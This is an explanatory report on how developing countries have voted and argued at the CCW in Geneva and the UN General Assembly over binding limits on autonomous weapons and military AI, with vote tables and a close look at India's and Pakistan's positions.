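# Why developing countries split over binding limits on military and frontier AI

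## What limits are being debated, and where are they decided?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and strike targets, and a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build increasingly capable general-purpose AI models. No worldwide treaty limits either activity. Governments have discussed whether one should since 2013, first for weapons and later for AI in general. Most of that discussion takes place at the United Nations, where developing countries hold about two-thirds of the seats. Those countries usually vote together on trade, aid and decolonisation, but they disagree on AI. Some want a treaty that outlaws certain weapons, while others prefer guidance that each state applies for itself.

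### Weapons, other military AI, and civilian AI

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One familiar type circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it with no operator approving that particular strike. The UN term is "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Diplomats discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) does the drafting. It consists of government delegations, not independent specialists. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, also discusses these weapons in New York. Its First Committee handles disarmament and votes on drafts before the full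 Assembly does.

Much military AI does less than this. Programs rank possible targets for an officer, sort intercepted messages or propose courses of action to a headquarters, and a person then decides. The CCW talks do not cover these uses. The First Committee addressed them in a separate resolution in 2024, which it approved by 165 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions. According to the United Nations summary, the resolution calls on states to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on areas other than autonomous weapons. Another text, on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, came to a vote in 2025. Outside the UN, a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, produces texts that are also voluntary.

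The difference between an autonomous weapon and a targeting aid is smaller in practice than their definitions suggest. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a machine's suggestion has little real control, but that approval may be enough to keep the system outside the scope of the Geneva talks.

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is debated separately from military AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a global dialogue for governments to discuss how to govern it. Both cover only non-military uses, and neither can impose limits. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. Draft resolutions on AI and development can also come before the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic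 affairs.

This division leaves some military uses of AI outside both forums. If an army builds a targeting program on a commercial frontier model, the panel may study the model but not the army's use of it, and the CCW will consider that use only if the program also selects and attacks targets by itself.

### What makes a limit binding

A binding instrument creates legal duties only for the states that join it. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires its parties to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors. A protocol is a treaty attached to another treaty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) contains few prohibitions itself and leaves them to its protocols, such as the 1995 ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Many who want a treaty on autonomous weapons have a new CCW protocol in mind. Declarations like the Political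 Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, are not legally binding, so a government can endorse one and then ignore it without breaking the law. Most General Assembly resolutions are also only recommendations, however large the majority behind them.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies even to weapons that no specific treaty covers. It forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that existing law applies in full, so Russia saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law does not settle how much control a person must keep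 over a machine that picks its own targets.

Their usual proposal is the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. How much it would change depends on what goes into each tier. On a narrow reading, the first tier covers only weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway, such as those whose effects the user cannot anticipate or confine. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a formal role in upholding the law of war, asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It also asked for a second-tier rule confining the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying civilians again by the time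 a weapon finds it, a problem that arises far less often with a warship. The ICRC warned that without such additions, a new text risked merely restating existing law.

### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The CCW, which meets in Geneva, works by consensus, so any party can block a decision by objecting. The General Assembly in New York decides by vote, and most resolutions need only a simple majority of the yes and no votes, since abstentions do not count. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's official voting record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Under the CCW's rule, a single party could have blocked it.

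*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that 76 states had asked to open negotiations on the basis of the expert group's draft. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or about 55 per cent of all parties. That share would carry most motions in the UN General Assembly, but in Geneva it only puts moral pressure on the other parties.

The need for consensus also shapes the wording long before a final decision. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the UN expert group's working draft, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state can therefore accept a paragraph for two years and still reopen it on the last night, when the others have most to lose. In September 2026, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

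Still, the rule has defenders, including some states that want a treaty. South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned at the same meeting against moving the subject out of the CCW, because states with different security interests and technical abilities all sit there. An agreement that includes the United States, Russia, China and India would cover states that build these weapons. The Assembly can convene a treaty conference over a minority's objections, as it did for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it cannot make the minority join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. Anyone choosing between the two forums has to judge whether a strong treaty without the main producers is worth more than a weak text that includes them.

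Some governments would rather use both the Geneva talks and the UN General Assembly. The Austrian disarmament official Alexander Kmentt said that the Geneva talks needed to reach treaty negotiations quickly and that the Assembly could generate momentum for them (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). The 2024 resolution provided for only two days of informal consultations in New York.

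Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly, but a state must ratify the CCW separately to become a party, and about a third of UN members have not done so. Most of them are developing countries. They had stayed out for decades before anyone raised autonomous weapons there, so their absence is not in itself a position on the subject. Among the larger African states, South Africa, Algeria, Morocco and Uganda are parties, but several of the most populous are not. The table gives the position in 2025 for some of the countries that matter most to the debate, along with their place in two of the groups through which developing countries coordinate.

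| Country | CCW | Non-Aligned Movement | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Party | Member | Member |
| Pakistan | Party | Member | Outside |
| Brazil | Party | Observer | Member |
| South Africa | Party | Member | Member |
| Indonesia | Outside | Member | Member |
| Egypt | Signatory only | Member | Member |
| Nigeria | Signatory only | Member | Partner country |
| Ethiopia | Outside | Member | Member |
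| Kenya | Outside | Member | Outside |

States outside the treaty can attend as observers, speak and submit proposals, but they cannot block a decision. The chair held a separate online consultation for them in January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Indonesia, one of the world's most populous countries, is therefore only an observer in Geneva, although it can vote on autonomous weapons in New York.

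### Who counts as a developing country

The UN has no agreed definition of a developing country. Its statisticians long sorted the world into developed and developing regions, but removed those headings from their standard country list in 2021. The UN has official criteria only for the "least developed countries", based on income, health and education, and economic vulnerability. Whether any other country counts as developing depends on custom and how the country describes itself. The closest thing to a list is the membership of the Group of 77.

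The G77 dates from 1964 and now lists 134 members, including China, which says it supports the group but does not belong to it. All nine countries in the table are members. The G77 negotiates on economic matters, above all in the Second Committee, where it often speaks for all its members. On weapons, developing countries usually speak through the Non-Aligned Movement instead, a group of some 120 states that grew out of the refusal to join either side in the Cold War. Indonesia has long coordinated the movement's disarmament work, which is awkward because it is not a party to the CCW.

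The African Group is a regional caucus. In New York it speaks for 54 states, but in the CCW it can speak only for the African parties, about half that number. It is separate from the African Union, which adopts policies through its summits and councils. BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. Russia and China are permanent members of the Security Council with large weapons industries, so a BRICS statement on AI is not simply the view of the developing world.

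At the September 2026 meeting, South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate, and India asked for more time to deliberate. Both belong to the G77, the Non-Aligned Movement and BRICS, none of which can compel a member to vote a particular way.

### Thirteen years of talks, and two votes

CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal meetings of experts from 2014. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they set up the expert group. It produced eleven non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but in 2021 the parties failed to agree on opening treaty negotiations. In 2023 they narrowed the group's job to formulating, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", wording that let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same draft. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch,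 circulated a first draft in 2024 and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings spread over three years. The group adopted the result in its report of 4 September 2026.

The text begins by describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said before adoption that this description depends on what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. On his reading, a weapon can fall outside the description if the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation as the target, but it falls inside if they specify only a class of target and leave the weapon to find examples.

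That wording may reach further than its drafters meant. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to form a functionally integrated whole, while the final draft requires only that they operate together. In a modern network, one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit fires, and the combination can change from hour to hour. Sari doubts that anyone could always say in advance which combination is the weapon. The chair held that the new wording means the same as the old.

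The rest of the text follows the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations, as France's delegate told the parties a week later. The text requires human judgement and control so that users comply with the law of war, sets out measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and addresses accountability. It covers less than the draft that entered the final week. Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), and the group dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

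The text also does not bind anyone. Panama, which wants a protocol, acknowledged this and regretted the text's gaps. Türkiye, which opposes a protocol, joined the consensus on the condition that the text is not binding, and put on record that wherever the text uses "must", it reflects duties that each state already has. The group asked the CCW's Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide on future work. In November the conference agreed to more talks but left open whether any eventual measures would be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

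In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In November, a draft on AI governance passed one of the Assembly's committees by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The G77 has more than 130 members with a vote in the Assembly. At least 100 of them must have supported the weapons resolution, since only 30 UN members did not. Even if all 79 votes for the AI governance draft came from the G77, some 50 of its members did not vote for it.

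## How have developing countries voted on autonomous weapons?

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and most developing countries have voted yes each time. Austria introduced the first three drafts. States vote on each resolution twice, in the First Committee in the autumn and in the full Assembly in December, and a state can change its vote or be absent the second time. The table gives yes votes, no votes and abstentions, in that order.

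| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Draft | 163 in favour | – |

The 2025 figures come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The 2026 figure comes from the committee.

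Yes votes have made up 90 to 93 per cent of all votes cast, including abstentions, in the six votes with complete totals. Human Rights Watch (2024) called the 166 yes votes of December 2024 a record and read them as evidence of growing support, but much of the increase came from higher turnout. The number of states taking part rose from 167 in December 2023 to 184 a year later, while the yes share slipped from 91 to 90 per cent.

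### Who withheld support

The table compares the First Committee's vote in November 2023 with the full General Assembly's vote in December 2024. The 2023 votes come from the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), and the 2024 votes come from Human Rights Watch's list of every state that opposed or abstained. The table includes China and every G77 member that withheld support in either vote.

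| Country | November 2023, committee | December 2024, full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| India | Against | Abstained |
| Mali | Against | In favour or absent |
| Niger | Against | In favour or absent |
| North Korea | Abstained | Against |
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained |
| Syria | Abstained | Abstained |
| United Arab Emirates | Abstained | In favour or absent |
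| Nicaragua | In favour | Abstained |
| Fiji | Did not vote | Abstained |

Türkiye, which is outside the G77 but counted as developing on some lists, abstained both times. The other no votes came from Russia and Belarus, and Israel abstained. Abstentions nearly doubled between the two votes, but six of the new abstentions came from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all of which had voted yes in 2023. The number of developing countries withholding support fell from nine to eight.

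Fiji's change is the oddest. It co-sponsored the 2023 draft, missed the committee vote on it, and abstained on the 2024 text. India moved the other way, from voting no to abstaining, while North Korea went from abstaining to voting no.

Between December 2024 and the vote a year later, abstentions in the full Assembly fell from fifteen to seven, while no votes rose from three to six. Five states had voted no in committee in 2025. The number of states withholding support in the Assembly fell from eighteen to thirteen, so at least five of the original eighteen voted yes or did not vote in 2025. The United States, Iran and Russia asked for separate votes on the text, and India, China, Indonesia and Liberia were among the states that explained their positions.

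Votes on individual paragraphs show more than the final tally. In UN resolutions, the preamble gives the reasons and the operative paragraphs contain the requests. Before the final vote in 2023, the committee voted separately on seven preamble paragraphs and all four operative ones. India, which wanted the subject kept in the CCW, voted for one preamble paragraph, against three and abstained on three. It abstained on all four operative paragraphs, so it did not vote against any individual request, but it voted against the resolution as a whole.

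Mali voted the same way as Russia on all eleven paragraphs. Both opposed the two operative paragraphs that would have brought in the views of outside organisations and put the subject on the next year's agenda, and abstained on the other two operative paragraphs. Niger abstained on all eleven paragraphs but voted against the text as a whole. The United Arab Emirates supported every operative paragraph but abstained on the whole text, which makes its later absence from the list of abstainers less surprising.

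Iran gave the fullest explanation for abstaining. Its delegate said that the draft did not define "lethal autonomous weapons", that human rights did not belong in a First Committee text, and that the draft cited a meeting that had excluded some states. Iran, which is not a party to the CCW, also objected to widening the expert group's work beyond the treaty's members.

South Africa, Namibia, Lesotho and the Republic of the Congo voted for the 2023 resolution but abstained on its second operative paragraph, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. Pakistan and Brazil supported all eleven paragraphs. India was the only one of the large developing countries most active on the subject to oppose the text. Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya voted for it.

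### What a yes vote commits a state to

A yes vote creates no legal duty and does not commit a country to supporting a treaty. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, but its delegate said in the same meeting that "the time is not right" to begin negotiating a binding instrument and that Washington opposed any parallel process outside the CCW. Argentina also voted yes, and its delegate reminded the committee that Argentina and other countries had proposed a protocol to the CCW with prohibitions and regulations.

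The two could agree because the resolution required little. Its main request, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), was for a report by the Secretary-General on states' views, with contributions from outside organisations, the Red Cross, scientists and industry. The Assembly also agreed to put the subject on its agenda again. The resolution mentioned an "urgent need" to address the concerns that autonomous weapons raise, but did not call for negotiations.

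The 2024 draft went further at first. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a small number of heavily armed states demanded cuts that greatly narrowed it. Human Rights Watch singled out the United States for opposing any negotiating mandate. The final text kept the two days of consultations in New York, to be held "in full complementarity" with the expert group in Geneva. That phrase reassured states that feared a rival forum, but it also limited how far the New York meeting could go.

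The sponsors also softened the preamble. In 2024 the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude negotiations" of a binding instrument. The 2025 text, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), noted his calls "to commence negotiations". The official text of the United Nations resolution also includes his remark that the CCW's work "is moving in the right direction". The 2025 resolution provided for no new round of consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or in what form.

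The resolution was stronger than its predecessors in one respect. In the operative part, the Assembly called on CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". This was the first time the word "negotiation" had appeared in a request on the subject rather than in a report of what the Secretary-General wanted. But the resolution gave no date and did not say the instrument should be binding.

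The softening probably helped to keep the support of states such as the United States in 2023 and 2024, but it did little to win over the developing countries that had stayed out. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained in both years. Some states voted for the 2025 text without liking all of it. In the full Assembly, nineteen states opposed or abstained on the third operative paragraph, but only thirteen did so on the resolution as a whole.

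Other votes on the same day in November 2023 suggest how little a yes vote can commit a country to. The committee also voted on annual resolutions supporting three existing treaties, on cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines and the arms trade. Egypt abstained on all three, Pakistan on cluster munitions and mines, and Cuba on mines and the arms trade, but each voted for the autonomous weapons draft. Cuba's delegate said that his country could not give up mines while it faced hostility from the United States. Egypt complained that the treaties on mines and cluster munitions were unbalanced and had been negotiated outside the UN.

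These governments object to particular treaties, sometimes because they cannot accept the weapons rules and sometimes because of the way others wrote the treaty. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons yet for them to object to. Their yes votes are consistent with wanting one, but do not show that they would join whatever treaty the negotiations produced.

India's 2023 vote against the autonomous weapons resolution looks harsher beside its votes on the three treaty resolutions. It abstained on all three but opposed this one, which only asked for a report. Mali voted for all three, so a general dislike of arms treaties cannot explain its vote against the autonomous weapons resolution.

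### Sponsors, speakers and attendance

Co-sponsoring a draft takes slightly more commitment than voting for it. Stop Killer Robots listed the committee-stage co-sponsors in each of the first three years. Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Kiribati, Mexico, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago appear on all three lists. Brazil joined in 2024, and Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela in 2025. India, Pakistan, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya appear on none of them.

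The list of sponsors has also become less European. Twenty-three European states, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, sponsored the 2023 draft, but only eight sponsored the 2025 one. Latin American and Caribbean sponsors rose from eleven to twelve and became the largest group in 2025. Most African states voted yes, but only two were sponsors each year, Sierra Leone and either Cabo Verde or Malawi.

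Many governments voted for UN work on autonomous weapons but took no further part in it. By August 2024 the Secretary-General had received 58 submissions covering more than 73 countries, fewer than half the number that had voted to request the report. Then 166 states approved the New York consultations, but 96 attended them in May 2025. Some small delegations cannot cover every meeting, and a few states may have thought a group statement represented them.

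### How many states want a treaty?

Nearly all counts of the stronger kinds of support come from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty, or from groups connected to it. Human Rights Watch helped to found the coalition, and Automated Decision Research is its monitoring project. These groups are well informed and publish their lists, but they have a stake in showing momentum. The UN's roll calls are the only official count, and they measure the weakest kind of support.

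Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that have expressed general support for a binding instrument, in any setting, since its monitoring began. This is the broadest of the campaign's figures. In January 2024, Human Rights Watch put the number at more than 100. A cumulative count like this rarely falls, because governments seldom announce that they have stopped wanting a treaty. Even so, the draft voted on in October 2026 received 163 yes votes, so at least 33 states voted for it without ever having asked for binding rules, according to the project's records.

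*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which Stop Killer Robots published halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, counts support voiced around a single decision. Its figure is therefore better evidence of current positions than a total built up over years. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), similarly reported that around 100 nations had backed the move, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

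In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement in Geneva for 42 countries. It called the expert group's draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said the 42 were ready to begin them within the CCW. Joining the statement is the most demanding of the signals, because a government that signs accepts a specific text as a basis for negotiations and can no longer delay by saying the draft needs more work. It is also the easiest to check, since the states put their names to one document.

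The number grew over the following year. Forty-four states backed the same position in a working paper that November, and Automated Decision Research counted 46 by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session. Brazil's updated statement, which 47 countries supported, added four more at the last session in September, bringing the total to 76.

The March total of 26 included states counted through a statement by the African Group's CCW parties, which also called for a legally binding instrument. A group statement can add many states to a count at once, including some whose delegates never spoke. Counting them is reasonable because members can dissociate themselves from a text they reject, but a group statement is weaker evidence of how hard each state would work for a treaty.

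Signatories to Brazil's statement asked for negotiations on "an instrument", and Automated Decision Research acknowledges that some of the 76 have not yet explicitly supported a binding one, so a few may be ready to negotiate but prefer a political declaration. The September total also refers to versions of the draft up to the start of the last session, before the final week's cuts.

Opinion is more evenly divided among the most active delegations than in these totals. Of the 26 countries that spoke most in the March 2026 session, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position, according to Automated Decision Research. Pakistan and Brazil were among the five busiest speakers, alongside Russia, Austria and the United States. India, Cuba, Mexico, Colombia, Panama and Singapore also spoke often.

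### The voluntary track

Since 2023 governments have also been able to endorse two main sets of voluntary principles. The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits in The Hague in February 2023. Nearly 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed that summit's "call to action". Kenya co-hosted the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, where 61 governments endorsed a longer "blueprint for action", but China and India did not. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final text. Neither the United States nor China signed it.

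The US-led political declaration on military AI, issued the same week as the Hague summit, had 58 endorsers by late 2024. Eleven belonged to the G77: Bahrain, the Dominican Republic, Liberia, Libya, Malawi, Morocco, Panama, Seychelles, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Tunisia. Whatever their view of a treaty, the larger developing countries had not endorsed it, including India, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt, Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya.

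Most of the eleven have not treated voluntary principles as an alternative to a treaty, though opponents of a treaty often present them that way. Panama endorsed the declaration and wants a CCW protocol. The Dominican Republic and Sri Lanka co-sponsored all three of Austria's drafts, and Malawi co-sponsored the second. In 2026 the African Group asked for a binding instrument on behalf of the African parties to the CCW, which include Malawi, Liberia, Morocco, Seychelles and Tunisia. The evidence for the last four is weaker because it is a group statement. Austria endorsed the declaration while leading the effort in New York. Endorsing voluntary rules places little burden on states with no advanced weapons programmes and leaves them free to seek a treaty.

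### Votes on AI in the military domain

The Netherlands and South Korea also brought the wider subject of military AI to the General Assembly. Their 2024 draft passed the full Assembly by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). In November 2025 the First Committee approved a second resolution by 163 to 5, again with 5 abstentions. In committee, the military AI draft received four more yes votes than the autonomous weapons draft in 2024 and seven more in 2025.

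The sponsors had designed the text to be easy to support. They proposed a "gradual step by step approach" that would respect different national paces and did not presume "a fixed endpoint", according to a United Nations transcript of their 2025 presentation. The main new element was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. States that want a treaty could accept this as a beginning, and states that oppose one could accept it because the text contained no commitment to go further.

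Developing countries still had reservations. Cuba, Algeria, Egypt, Mexico and Argentina explained their positions in 2024, and Egypt, Mexico and India did so in 2025. Iran asked for separate votes in both years. In the 2024 committee vote, fifteen states abstained on the first operative paragraph but only eight withheld support from the whole text, so at least seven had doubts about that paragraph but did not withhold support in the final vote.

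In November 2025, 163 states voted for the military AI resolution at the UN, but three months later only 35 signed the text at the A Coruña summit. Fewer governments attended the summit, and its text was more specific. But a government that signs a summit declaration also endorses principles for its own armed forces, while one that votes for the resolution supports little more than another meeting.

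## Why do India and Pakistan take opposite sides?

India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and Pakistan voted for it. Ten years earlier, Pakistan had been the first country to call for a ban. Yet both countries have large armies and nuclear weapons, and both claim Kashmir, over which they have fought several wars. Neither has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises only five states as nuclear powers. Both belong to the CCW, so either can block an agreement there.

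India and Pakistan also take the same view of some older weapons. At the meeting where they split over autonomous weapons, both abstained on resolutions supporting the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. According to the United Nations record, they gave much the same reason for keeping mines. India's delegate cited the legitimate defence needs of states with long borders, and Pakistan's delegate called mines an integral part of its defence because no natural obstacle protects its frontier.

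The most obvious difference between India and Pakistan is military spending, which may partly explain their positions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India spent about $86 billion on its armed forces in 2024 and Pakistan about $10 billion. India may expect to win a race in autonomous weapons, while Pakistan may want to prevent one. But this explanation leaves out China, which worries Indian planners at least as much as Pakistan does, and it does not explain why India voted yes in 2025.

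### India's objections

India argues mainly about where states should discuss autonomous weapons. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that the CCW was the right forum because it balances military necessity, meaning the force an army needs to defeat its enemy, against humanitarian aims. He said a second process in New York would duplicate effort and spending. He wanted the expert group to agree first on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems and to keep the emphasis on "lethal", as Israel and China also urged that day. Without that word, the talks could spread to systems not designed to kill.

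The forum matters because India can block a text in the CCW but not in the Assembly. It stayed away from the Assembly's 2017 conference on banning nuclear weapons. In *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING) Regional Disarmament Cluster* (2024), a collection of that year's explanations from its Permanent Mission to the UN, India denied that the resulting treaty binds it or helps to form customary international law, which binds states through general practice even when they have signed nothing. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in New York would pose the same problem for India.

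India's firmest legal objection concerns human rights law. In 2023 it cast the only vote against a preamble paragraph in which the Assembly affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. India has since argued that human rights are outside the First Committee's remit and that only humanitarian law governs war. It told the committee in 2024 that it accepts no obligations under human rights law in armed conflict, including in the use of military AI, and it repeated this in the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2025).

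The International Court of Justice disagreed in a 1996 advisory opinion, holding that the right to life still applies in wartime, although the law of war decides which killings are unlawful. The practical difference is largest where soldiers operate among civilians for many years, because human rights law generally allows lethal force only as a last resort and requires the state to investigate deaths. Indian forces have operated among civilians in Kashmir for decades. India's explanations of vote do not mention Kashmir, so any connection is an inference.

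These objections rest on the view that existing law is enough, at least for now. *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (Pradhan 2025) gives the fullest account of this view. Meghna Pradhan, an analyst at the Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, does not speak for the government in the paper. She explains that India wants states to judge a weapon by its effects and not by the technology inside it. The CCW, for example, bans lasers designed to blind people but not lasers in general. India also expects autonomy to improve targeting and reduce harm to civilians, and it wants people to answer for whatever a weapon does.

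The comparison with lasers works only against critics who object to a weapon's effects. Many supporters of a treaty object to a machine choosing whom to kill, even if the strike harms no one but its target. Egypt's delegate said in 2023 that an algorithm might work out what is legal but never what is ethical. India answers that a human commander remains responsible, which addresses who takes the blame afterwards but not how much that commander has to know or decide before the attack.

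India has also warned that too much talk of risk could lead to the "stigmatization" of technologies that poorer countries need for development. It made this argument in a February 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating body in Geneva, according to Ballawar (2026), *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*. The argument does not appear in India's explanations of vote on autonomous weapons, but the same concern recurs in its position on civilian AI. Pradhan likewise writes that legal limits on military technology could deprive countries of civilian benefits.

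### From no to yes

India voted against the annual resolution in 2023, abstained in 2024 and voted for it in 2025. Readers can trace the change by subject in the 2024 and 2025 statements from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, both titled *India’s Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster*. The table gives India's votes in the First Committee.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
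|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights law in the preamble | Against | Against | Abstained |
| Concepts that India called contested | Against | Against | No objection stated |
| Requests for further action | Abstained on all four | Abstained on two | No objection stated |
| Whole draft | Against | Abstained | In favour |

The text changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 India abstained on the two operative paragraphs that it associated with "parallel mandates and processes". The 2025 draft provided for no new consultations in New York, which removed India's main complaint.

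A smaller change, to the wording on regional stability, may have mattered almost as much. In 2023 India alone voted against a preamble paragraph expressing concern about the effect of autonomous weapons on "regional and international stability". Its delegate said states had no agreement, let alone consensus, on the concept of regional stability. In 2024 India again voted against a paragraph for introducing contentious concepts. The equivalent passage in the 2025 resolution, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, refers to "international peace and security" and does not mention regional stability.

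India acknowledged the sponsors' efforts "to accommodate our concerns", which suggests that the two sides had negotiated over the wording. It withdrew none of its arguments and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum. It described the expert group's task as finding elements of an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The resolution referred to "future negotiation", a phrase that India had not accepted before, but negotiation could still end in a non-binding declaration.

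India has also shown some signs of softening. In 2025 it abstained on the human rights paragraph after twice voting against earlier versions. Changes in the text may explain part of this shift too, because in 2024 India had also objected to a reference to international criminal law, while in 2025 it complained only about human rights law.

India's votes on military AI in general support the same reading. It voted for the 2024 and 2025 resolutions, abstaining only on paragraphs that raised human rights law. The United States and Russia opposed the 2025 resolution, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The CCW does not cover most of this subject, so discussing it in New York does not compete with the CCW talks in Geneva. India had objected to a rival forum, and once the sponsors of the autonomous weapons draft stopped proposing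 one, it could vote for that draft too.

The October 2026 vote count of 163 in favour does not show whether India voted yes again, but its conduct in Geneva a month earlier is better evidence of its position. India joined the consensus on the expert group's text, which 128 countries accepted according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). When others then asked for a mandate to negotiate, India asked for more time to deliberate. Its yes vote in 2025 reflected a change in the text put to the vote much more than a change in India's position.

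### Two borders and an old grievance

China helps explain India's caution. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley in June 2020, and at least 24 died. The two armies then kept tens of thousands of troops facing each other along their disputed border. Pradhan points to China's plans for "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI and autonomous systems take over much of the fighting, and argues that India must not fall behind. She also fears a legal framework that would favour more advanced countries by setting limits after they had built what they needed.

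India is building such systems at home. Its defence ministry presented 75 AI products in 2022. In 2024 the army received its first batch of the Nagastra-1, an Indian-made loitering munition (a small drone that circles until an operator sends it into a target). The defence research agency published guidelines for trustworthy military AI the same year. India sees its own development work as a reason to wait, since a government still learning what its industry can make does not know what it would give up under a treaty. Without naming any country, Brazil's delegate described this attitude to the committee in 2023, saying that states with ambitions to develop these weapons would rather understand them before accepting limits.

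India's experience with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also influences its position. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, and supplier countries responded by restricting the technology they sold it. Indian officials still resent the classification. Speaking of nuclear-weapon-state status, India's mission told the UN First Committee in 2024, "It is not a conferment that we seek". Pradhan writes that India does not want states to put autonomous weapons behind legal barriers as they did with nuclear technology.

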